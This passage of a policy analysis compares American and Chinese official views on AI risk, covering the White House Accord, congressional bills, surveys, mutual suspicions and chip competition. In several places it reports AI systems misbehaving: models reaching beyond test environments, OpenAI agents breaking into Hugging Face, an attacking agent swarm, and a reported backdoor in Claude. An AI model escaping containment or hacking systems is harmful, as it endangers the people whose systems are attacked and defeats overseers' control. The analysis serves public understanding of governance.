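American sceptics point to Beijing's behaviour. A China specialist told Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) that China used earlier talks mainly to learn about the United States and often sent diplomats without technical expertise. In Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, sees little willingness in China to make and keep strong international commitments on AI safety,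 but thinks the two countries will eventually need to cooperate. Even if his doubts are justified, China's concern could be sincere, because a government can fear an AI disaster and still refuse foreign limits on what it builds.

*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) presents the opposite case with a collection of encouraging statements by Chinese officials and scientists. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants an international treaty to restrict advanced AI. In 2023, for example, China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, said humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". In January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compared reckless competition between countries to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore.

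The quotations are useful, but MIRI chose them to support its case. It ends one passage from Xi's speech just before the sentence about "overstretching" national security. It also mixes officials with scholars such as Zeng Yi, who told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. Zeng's warning shows that a prominent Chinese scientist can say this in public, but it does not commit the government. China is drafting a mandatory standard for AI agents, which should be better evidence of official priorities, especially if it requires companies to prove that people can stop an agent that resists.

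## What do American leaders fear from AI?

American leaders fear different things from AI. President Trump mostly fears losing the lead in AI to China. His security officials worry about AI systems that can hack. Some members of Congress want to ban superintelligence, and several heads of AI companies warn that they could lose control of what they are building. In a 2026 survey of national security practitioners, most of them current or former officials, the top concern was America's adversaries misusing AI.

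### From misuse to dominance

The Biden administration concentrated on severe misuse. Its executive order of October 2023 required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and to share safety test results. The order targeted models that could help non-experts make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. Loss of control was therefore already an official American concern in 2023, though a less prominent one than weapons.

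Trump revoked that order on returning to office in 2025 and did not issue a fuller one for more than 16 months, according to The Korea Times' *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (2026). In July 2025, the White House released its AI Action Plan, a strategy for keeping the United States dominant in AI. GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* describes the plan's three main methods as speeding up private innovation, building infrastructure and leading on AI policy and security. Under the plan, agencies were also to test frontier models for cyber and weapons risks and check Chinese models for Communist Party censorship.

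Later statements gave safety even less attention. A December 2025 order made "global AI dominance" through "minimally burdensome" regulation US policy (Federal Register, 2025). At the India AI Impact Summit, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected global governance of AI and recalled with approval that Vice President JD Vance had tried to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity" (Kratsios, 2026).

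Concern about AI-enabled hacking brought safety back to American leaders' attention. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its Mythos model because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 2 June Trump signed an order on advanced AI. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) justified the order by pointing to models that can discover unknown vulnerabilities and carry out complex cyber operations with little human help.

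The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* sets up a voluntary process. Officials run classified tests of a model's hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether the model is powerful enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this process to create a compulsory licence.

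Outsiders cannot easily judge how well this works. The framework was still confidential in September, when the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies asked Trump to publish it.

The administration also asks for restraint when it sees a specific danger. The New York Times reported in early December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research after their models found weaknesses in cryptography. Officials and companies agreed that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The two companies restricted access to their findings but announced no pause.

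### Trump's changing tone

Trump used to sound more worried about AI. In a 2024 conversation with the YouTuber Logan Paul, he mused that a deepfake could start a nuclear war (Smith, 2025, *Trump is betting his presidency on AI. Can he sell it?*). He said people had to be "very careful" with AI, but that America had to lead China because AI was coming anyway. An administration official told Smith that Trump's interest grew when he saw how much money AI companies could invest.

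Trump's strongest dismissal of AI risk came in September 2026. On the 12th, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI publicly agreed. The next day, Trump blamed the warnings on "negative forces", as WSVN's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* reported, though he also said "we can put guardrails". On the 14th, he called the idea that AI would take over the world and destroy humanity a "HOAX", according to an Associated Press report in Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres*. He added that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

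By early November Trump was telling CBS "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave America in "a deep second position" behind China. *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*, a Reuters report carried by the Indian Express, adds that he was open to working with Democrats on safeguards. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

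Trump's description of the danger changed more than his position on guardrails. He already accepted in September that some were possible, and in November he still made them conditional on staying ahead of China. The most likely reason for the change is political, since the CBS interview followed midterm elections in which Democrats won both chambers of Congress, according to a Bulgarian report based on Reuters. The same report also describes pressure against regulation, with the Nasdaq share index falling 5.5% on 5 November as investors worried that new rules would slow the industry.

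Trump also told CBS that China had no such restrictions, although China requires tests before launch. If he believes that China has no restrictions, he will tend to see any American rule as a handicap.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign.

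The signatories committed themselves to four layers of checks, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from getting into other systems in unintended ways.
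2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator does its own assessment.
4. A committee of independent board members oversees the process and receives the reports.

Officials and the companies agreed on dates when they met on 3 December. According to CNA, by 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its outside auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by then.

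The first layer deals with a small-scale version of the danger Trump had called a hoax two weeks earlier. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed cases in which their models reached beyond test environments. But nobody can enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding", and each company hires its own auditor. Auditors can find problems that a company has missed, but the accord doesn't give them the power to stop a release.

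The signatories read the accord differently. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility. The text is consistent with both views, since it says that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (IANS, *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*).

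A few days later Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" to lead on AI policy. Its heads are the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026).

### China as the main danger

Many Republicans see slowing AI development as a risk in itself, because China might not slow down too. In a 2025 interview with The New York Times, Vance worried that if America paused and China did not, Americans could end up "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, told reporters in September 2026 that AI needed "some guardrails" so that it "doesn't run away", but that losing America's edge over China would be a national security threat.

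This is an argument against the United States pausing alone. It is a weak argument against rules that would slow development only a little, such as audits, and Johnson's position is compatible with those.

Members of Congress who want tighter chip controls also fear China, but they often disagree with the White House about what to sell it. In 2025 the Republican senator Jim Banks and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren backed a bill to give American buyers priority in buying advanced chips. Tom Cotton, another Republican senator, proposed location checks to catch chips smuggled abroad. They feared that American hardware would strengthen China's armed forces and AI companies.

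### Superintelligence and Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). On 23 September he and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, published a bill that would also pause the development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Sanders wants the ban mainly because he fears that a system smarter than people could act independently of them. In Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), a Google DeepMind engineer who supports the bill says the current path will most likely lead to an "existential catastrophe".

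Under the bill, people who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could have to hand over their technology to be destroyed, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). The bill would also ban what Casar calls "AI building AI", which the leading companies already do to some extent.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* may define superintelligence too broadly. The summary by Sanders and Casar includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Today's best models arguably already qualify. Casar says that nobody is trying to take away people's ChatGPT, but the definition would need to be narrower to guarantee that.

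Sanders and Casar also answer the objection about China by calling for the United States to seek international agreements that would stop anyone from building superintelligence, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* adds that the bill supports export controls for the same purpose. Sanders and Cotton could therefore vote for the same chip restrictions for different reasons. But the domestic pause would not depend on an agreement, so China could gain ground before one is reached.

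More modest bills have support from both parties. A bill from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran would require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models. The FRONTIER Act, from the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, would require independent audits and let the government step in when a model poses a catastrophic risk. Republicans have raised concerns about superintelligence before. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, criticised a bill from the Republican senator Josh Hawley that would have required developers to give the government their code and model weights on request, and officials to consider nationalising AI systems that might become superintelligent.

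Other members of Congress have more immediate worries. At a House roundtable, Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, raised the military's use of AI in the war with Iran and AI's energy use, according to the Office of Rep. Min. Former President Barack Obama has urged Democrats to campaign on AI safety, job losses and the protection of children.

With Democrats controlling Congress from January 2027, the audit and shutdown bills are more likely to pass. The ban is still unlikely, because Trump could veto it and many Democrats have not endorsed it.

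### Company leaders who warn and build

In his essay, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face in July could take over "the entire internet". Altman agreed that companies should pace development and said they needed the government's help with "international coordination".

Both companies kept expanding. On the day of the accord, OpenAI launched more autonomous products. The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. In a leaked prospectus for selling shares, Anthropic set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". That warning is weaker evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe than Amodei's essay, because companies list every possible danger in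 a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits.

Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for rules that could bankrupt them. Vance told reporters he felt "a bit weird" about companies "begging" for regulation, according to Financial Express' *'Fear plays into China's hands'* (2026). Companies might want regulation for at least two reasons. A rule that binds every company would let each one slow down without losing customers to the others, and large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones. Only the first motive is respectable, but a company can have both.

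Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, thinks people exaggerate the risks. His company would sell fewer chips if AI development slowed, so he has a financial reason to think so, just as the others have reasons to make their products sound powerful. The warnings from staff are harder to explain by self-interest. Over the summer, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies warned in an open letter that AI could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it.

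### What officials say in private

Surveys of American officials are rare. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found only one earlier study of what US policymakers thought about AI, and it also covered local officials.

The best recent evidence comes from Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*. They surveyed 111 national security practitioners between 30 April and 15 July 2026 for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Of these, 87% were serving or had served in the US government, including former under secretaries and retired generals. Asked to name the three greatest AI threats to national security, they gave these answers most often:

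- 72% chose misuse by adversaries, for example to make biological or cyber weapons.
- 51% chose automated disinformation.
- 39% chose security flaws in AI systems themselves.
- 39% chose people gradually handing over decisions to AI.

Many respondents also worried about losing control of AI. The median respondent put the chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years at 33%, but answers varied widely, with the middle half ranging from 15% to 75%. The Institute for Security and Technology's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), misreports this as 33% of respondents expecting it to happen.

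Among those who answered both questions, 61% put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they would accept for the sake of American leadership. Yet they did not want to stop developing AI. When asked to weigh speed against safety, 38% chose a balanced approach, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed. The Pentagon sides more clearly with speed, stating in its January 2026 AI strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

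These practitioners may be more worried than officials in general. The researchers recruited them through professional networks, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, supported the survey. On the other hand, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) notes that the survey closed just before the attack on Hugging Face became public. News of the attack would probably have increased their concern.

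Less is known about what congressional staff fear from AI. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) found in April that only 11% of respondents thought the current Congress was likely to pass a federal AI framework. HillFaith's *Most Congressional Aides Want Fed/State Mix of AI Regs* reports that 57% of aides in another survey wanted a mix of federal and state rules, with almost no difference between the parties. Trump, by contrast, wants to limit the states' role. Neither poll included a question about which dangers the aides feared.

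### How officials compare with the public and with Beijing

The administration's views on AI are further from American public opinion than those of the security practitioners. Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, and in a spring survey by YouGov (2026), 54% described themselves as cautious about advances in AI and 47% as concerned. Voters in political battlegrounds strongly favour a new federal AI agency and a government-designed safety test, according to the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows*, but Trump's June order leaves testing voluntary. Trump has also compared data centres to oil, while most Americans oppose having one nearby.

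No survey has asked all these groups the same question, so the table is only a rough comparison.

| Group | Main concern | Other prominent concerns | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump administration | Losing the lead to China | Cyberattacks | Orders and speeches |
| US security practitioners | Misuse by adversaries | Disinformation | Tkeshelashvili and colleagues |
| American public | No full ranking, but human control matters to more people than competing with China | Data centres, jobs | AP-NORC and other polls |
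| Chinese leadership | Falling behind, and content it cannot control | Weapons, jobs, loss of control | Policies and speeches |
| Chinese policy advisers | Misinformation | Jobs | Sheehan's informal poll of about a dozen |

Disinformation worries experts in both countries, but it is a poor subject for an agreement because the Americans mainly mean foreign influence campaigns, while Beijing also means political views that American law protects.

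Cyberattacks are a more promising shared concern, though each government partly fears attacks by the other. Trump's order is meant to protect American systems from adversaries, and China's state security minister has called American models a threat to Chinese infrastructure. Neither government is likely to give up its own hacking tools. They have a clearer common interest in stopping models that attack systems without anyone's instruction. The accord covers such models, and a senior Chinese internet regulator warned about them the same month.

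Both governments also fear that criminals and terrorists will use AI. Trump's order tells the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use it to break into computers, while China's TC260 worries that terrorists could use it to learn to make weapons. Neither government gains if such groups succeed, so the two are less at odds over this threat than over cyberattacks between states.

Agreement is strongest on nuclear command. In the practitioners' survey, 96% said that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons, and 89% opposed letting AI control nuclear command systems autonomously. Biden and Xi had already agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In July 2026 a Senate committee approved a ban on AI making launch decisions, but left out a proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting.

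A president could keep the promise that a human will make the launch decision and still order a strike because of a false AI warning. The 42 specialists who answered the survey's nuclear questions were most worried about mistaken AI recommendations and about people trusting a machine too readily when time is short. These worries may be why 72% of them wanted measures to build confidence between countries, such as sharing information about how each uses AI in nuclear command.

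## What does each side believe about the other, and is it true?

Most common American and Chinese beliefs about each other's approach to AI are exaggerated, but few are baseless. The Chinese belief that Washington will not restrain American companies is the best supported. The American belief that Beijing wants to use AI safety to slow the United States down has the least evidence.

### "China does not care about AI safety"

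According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Trump has claimed that China has no restrictions on AI, and Bessent has written that the main danger to AI safety would be another country setting "the global standard". Trump's claim overlooks the tests China requires before a model is launched. But those tests mostly concern content, and a model can pass them and still help someone build a weapon. The focus on content is consistent with the political requirements that Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) finds in the country's technical standards.

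A better test is what companies do beyond the legal minimum. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven reviewers, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Zeng Yi of Beijing, graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence from before 4 June 2026. The table shows the American and Chinese companies, with their overall scores out of 4.3 in brackets.

| Company | Country | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety framework | Existential safety |
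|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | US | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | US | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D |
| Meta | US | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F |
| Z.ai | China | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F |
| xAI | US | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F |

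The American companies' scores average 1.78 and the Chinese companies' 0.74. All three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment, which includes testing models for dangerous abilities. None of the three had published a safety framework, a document explaining which dangers a company looks for and what it will do about them. The reviewers described leaving the matter to government guidance as "complete passivity". Z.ai and Alibaba did better than Meta and xAI on current harms, a category that includes watermarking and privacy, where Chinese companies have binding rules to follow.

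Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* gives a similar account, based on conversations at this year's World AI Conference in Shanghai. It reports that Chinese frontier labs generally treat safety as a legal requirement rather than a research priority of their own. Some of the people interviewed blamed American chip restrictions, which leave labs with less computing power for testing. The restrictions may explain limited testing, but they don't prevent a company from publishing a safety framework.

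The grades partly measure openness, because the reviewers relied mainly on public documents and a survey. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer the survey, and neither did xAI, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes. Some Chinese companies have also done more on safety since June. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, has reported a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 model, a new safety department at ByteDance and limits on cyber offence at Kimi.

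State-backed bodies do more than the companies. In 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a detailed framework for managing frontier risks, and the laboratory released test results with it, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. In July 2025 the industry ministry's think tank tested 15 models from three companies and found serious risks, but ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* points out that the think tank withheld the names behind most of its results. In February 2026 the think tank expanded its benchmark to cover frontier risks, Concordia AI reports.

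Companies in both countries have a poor record of keeping safety promises. As of October 2025, none of the Chinese companies that signed safety commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit had fulfilled them, though AI Frontiers calls compliance patchy worldwide. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous.

The belief is wrong about the Chinese state. China's leading companies do visibly less about frontier risks than the three best American companies, but xAI's overall score is in the same range as the Chinese companies' scores.

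### "China is racing to build superintelligence"

OpenAI has claimed that China is "determined to overtake us by 2030", according to ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*. Sam Altman made a similar claim in 2017, when he warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch, Transformer reports.

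Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, challenged the belief in a 2025 paper. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his argument that the US-China race for global dominance began as a fiction and in important respects still is one. A race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and he finds the strong version of the story almost entirely in the West. In his view, the real race to AGI is between companies, most of them based in the United States.

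Chinese policy gives his argument considerable support. The "AI+" plan never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The state's economic planner has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which spread through the economy over decades. The government also has not pooled the country's computing power, which a state project to build AGI would probably require. (These points appear in a Transformer article based largely on a paper that the article's author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so the article is not independent of his argument.) Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds that Chinese companies compete mainly on efficiency, adoption and physical products such as robots.

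Spending is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Four American technology companies have announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, while Z.ai, then called Zhipu, had raised about $2 billion from investors and its share listing. But export controls keep Chinese companies short of chips, and a company may want superintelligence without having the money to pursue it the way American companies do.

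Zilan Qian, who also made the "last bus" argument, thinks the reassuring view of China is becoming harder to defend. Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* starts from the Five-Year Plan of March 2026, which calls for exploring paths to *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The term can mean either "general-purpose AI" or "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). The first translation was safe for a 2017 document, but the new plan lists general-purpose models separately, so Qian reads the term as AGI. The heads of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek have talked about building AGI.

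Many Chinese scientists expect AGI to need a body. They imagine robots that learn by acting in the physical world, which would take much longer than the American vision of software that rewrites itself. But some Chinese labs are also working on software that improves itself, though they don't use the American name for it. The state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute said its system had found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. In February 2026 the company MiniMax said AI was writing 80% of its new code.

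In NBC News' *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence*, Helen Toner of Georgetown University rejects the idea that China cares only about AI applications. She says some Chinese researchers and parts of the government have long been interested in superintelligence, although the interest is mainly among smaller companies such as DeepSeek.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) concludes that China does not yet appear bent on racing, partly because AI lacks the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. That reason is getting weaker. According to RANE's *Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026), Chinese officials discussed export limits on advanced models with companies in July 2026 and considered treating leaks of model technology as a national security offence. By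 late October, AI Safety in China was describing new Chinese export controls on AI, though it did not expect them to end the release of open weights.

Judging by the public evidence, the Chinese government is not racing to build superintelligence. Qian's description of it as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled" seems about right. Several Chinese companies do want to build AGI, and the government does not appear to be stopping them.

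### "China wants to slow America down"

As his September summit with Xi ended, Trump told reporters that "they want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He may not have meant the Chinese, because less than two weeks earlier he had accused people who wanted a slowdown of a conspiracy that could let China get ahead. Doug Kelly, who runs the American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, does blame China. He says Chinese propaganda is behind a coordinated push to stop Americans building data centres. But Americans have plenty of their own reasons to oppose data centres, such as electricity bills.

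China is behind, so it would gain if the United States slowed down alone. But when Dario Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk all called for slower development in September, China's Foreign Ministry didn't welcome the idea. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that the ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, complained about "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". That was an odd response for a government that wanted an American slowdown, though Beijing may have disliked the proposal because Amodei wanted the slowdown to include China and wanted America to keep its lead.

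There is also little sign that China is using the official talks for this purpose. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, admits that Beijing has not publicly set out a clear agenda, which leaves the United States to propose many of the topics. Xiao Qian is deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University and has no obvious reason to make China look unprepared. When Asia Society's Chinese contacts requested a goodwill gesture, they most often asked the United States to remove Chinese companies from its trade blacklists. That would help China speed up but would not slow the United States.

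### "Chinese models are the dangerous ones"

On 20 November Bessent said American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, makes the argument more carefully. It lists at least seven Chinese developers whose systems are very capable at coding and acting as agents, and stresses that they release these systems with open weights.

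Open weights are the most convincing part of this case. Lawfare reports that a joint American and British evaluation found Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, roughly equal to the best American models from about six months earlier. If that gap holds, an ability that an American company keeps behind safeguards could be free for anyone to download half a year later. Hacking is the obvious worry. RANE judges Z.ai's GLM 5.2 almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding software flaws, although finding a flaw is easier than writing a working attack.

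But American models had these abilities first, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The US government has also treated American models as dangerous. In June the Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security.

Chinese institutions similarly see American models as dangerous. China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Claude, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model. The best American models can do more damage, while Chinese open-weight models are harder to control once released, so neither country can fairly single out the other's models as dangerous.

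### "American safety talk is a cover for containment"

The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, dismissed Amodei's September essay as "packed with containment provisions targeting China". Chinese scholars tend to be more measured. In AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University says the two countries should cooperate on specific risks, such as cyberattacks and loss of control. But she warns against making AI security "an all-purpose justification" for restricting civilian AI, open-source models and scientific exchange. She also says China would not accept risk-assessment rules that the United States wrote alone.

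The suspicion has a real basis. Amodei's essay called for both global pacing and continued limits on China's access to chips. In 2024 he had proposed an "entente" in which allied democracies would build AI quickly and deny rivals the chips they needed to keep up. Some of the people whom Transformer links to Biden's chip controls had also worked on extreme risks from AI, including Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Oxford. A Chinese official who compared the supporters of AI safety with the supporters of export controls would find many of the same names.

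The timing of American policy has made this worse. After Kimi K3 came out, while the two governments were preparing to talk, Bessent raised the possibility of sanctioning Chinese AI companies. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asks what cooperation on frontier AI safety would even look like if the United States also restricts China's computing power.

However, calling AI safety a "cover" for containment implies a hidden purpose, and Americans who want to contain China say so openly. Senators who want tighter chip controls cite China's armed forces and AI companies, and don't need arguments about rogue AI. Most American safety proposals would also be a poor way to contain China, because they would bind American companies. Compulsory audits, shutdown requirements and the bill to ban superintelligence would all slow American developers before they affected anyone in China.

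Containment is therefore a real American policy, and some prominent safety advocates support it, but it isn't the secret purpose of American work on AI safety. Chinese officials have good reason to check how each proposal would affect China's access to chips, but they would be mistaken to dismiss the warnings that come with it.

### "American companies exaggerate the danger for gain"

In September China's Commerce Ministry accused the United States of pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry". It was responding to an American advisory that accused Chinese developers of copying abilities from American models. Many people in both countries suspect that companies profit from frightening talk.

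American companies have often exaggerated the danger from China. In its comments on Trump's AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times, even in its case for looser copyright rules. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned Californians that a safety bill, SB 1047, would "let China take the lead on AI". Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer, "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that warnings like these have led American politicians to sacrifice regulation at home.

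The danger from AI itself is harder to dismiss as marketing, and China's own government does not dismiss it. On the same Sunday that the Global Times attacked Amodei's essay, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, published his warning about the hacking abilities of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Rebecca Arcesati writes in ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* that Chinese officials tried to get access to Mythos and failed. Their attempt suggests that they did not think it was hype.

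The AI Safety Index reviewers had the opposite complaint, that the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI sounded more reassuring in public than their companies' behaviour justified. A company can exaggerate how powerful its models are and also understate how badly it controls them, since both help sales.

### "Washington will not restrain its own companies"

Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai, drawing on Stanford's AI Index, argue that the United States has many more AI rules than it used to but no effective control of the risks. They point out that the average score on an index of how much major developers disclose about their models fell from 58 to 40. They also cite a rise in recorded AI incidents from 233 to 362 in two years, but that could mean people are using AI more.

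American officials have given them many statements to quote. After the September summit, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". According to Concordia AI, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council in 2025 that Washington would "totally reject" centralised global governance of AI. Such statements affect the debate inside China. At a meeting in Shanghai that year, a Chinese participant said the opening line of Trump's AI Action Plan, about a race for global dominance, made it very hard for Chinese advocates of guardrails to make their case.

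The suspension of Fable 5 is the clearest exception, and similar restrictions on OpenAI's Sol model followed. But the administration used export-control powers, and RANE describes the Fable order as blocking access by foreigners. Beijing probably saw this more as containment than as restraint.

The belief is largely true as of December 2026, because the government's tests of frontier models are voluntary and nobody can enforce the White House Accord. It may become less true if the new Congress passes an audit or shutdown law. But the US government can act quickly when its officials are frightened.

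### Why these beliefs last

People on both sides treat a rival's abilities as evidence of its intentions. But a tool that writes code is useful whether or not its owner wants superintelligence, so MiniMax's progress reveals little about Beijing's aims. Misjudging a rival's abilities can also do harm. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) reports that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed their haste on wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress, and that Western observers have often overestimated Chinese AI.

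One speaker's views also don't necessarily represent a whole country's. Qian, in *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai that makes fun of the hype, and advises anyone who asks whether China takes AGI seriously to decide first what they mean by "AGI" and by "China". Alibaba's chief executive talks about superintelligence, but ChinaTalk's *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled* notes that the company has a strong financial incentive to do so. The Global Times mistook one American's view for the country's when it treated Amodei's essay as an American "Cold War playbook", but Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown two days after the essay appeared.

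Translation adds to the confusion. In Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), Guo seems to be attacking people who worry about AI. In Xinhua's Chinese report, his words are closer to "spreading all kinds of threat narratives". A reporter had just asked him about the proposed slowdown and about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would endanger America, so he may have been objecting mainly to Amodei's claim. But Xinhua's Chinese headline uses the phrase "AI threat narratives", which fits the English version better. An American who read only the English version would have little reason to suspect any ambiguity.

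Secrecy makes all these errors harder to correct. Americans cannot tell which Chinese models failed the industry ministry's tests, and Chinese researchers cannot examine Mythos or see the results of the NSA's classified tests. Meetings between scientists would help, but Xiao says they have become rarer. She wants researchers to be able to attend without worrying that going will hinder their future travel or academic exchanges.

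## How does competition over chips and models affect the chance of cooperation?

Competition makes a broad US-Chinese agreement on AI less likely, because both governments see the lead as too valuable to risk. But it has not ruled out narrower cooperation. On 19 November 2026, three days after the Trump administration announced its most significant chip rule so far, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and, according to the Chinese account, promised to cooperate more on AI. How far they could cooperate depends more on what each government thinks it would gain by winning alone than on the exact size of the American lead.

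### How far ahead is the United States?

On most measures, the best Chinese models are three to seven months behind the best American ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, gives the shortest estimate. For each open-weight model, Raschka calculated how much earlier a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well on an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. The index combines many tests into one estimate of general ability.

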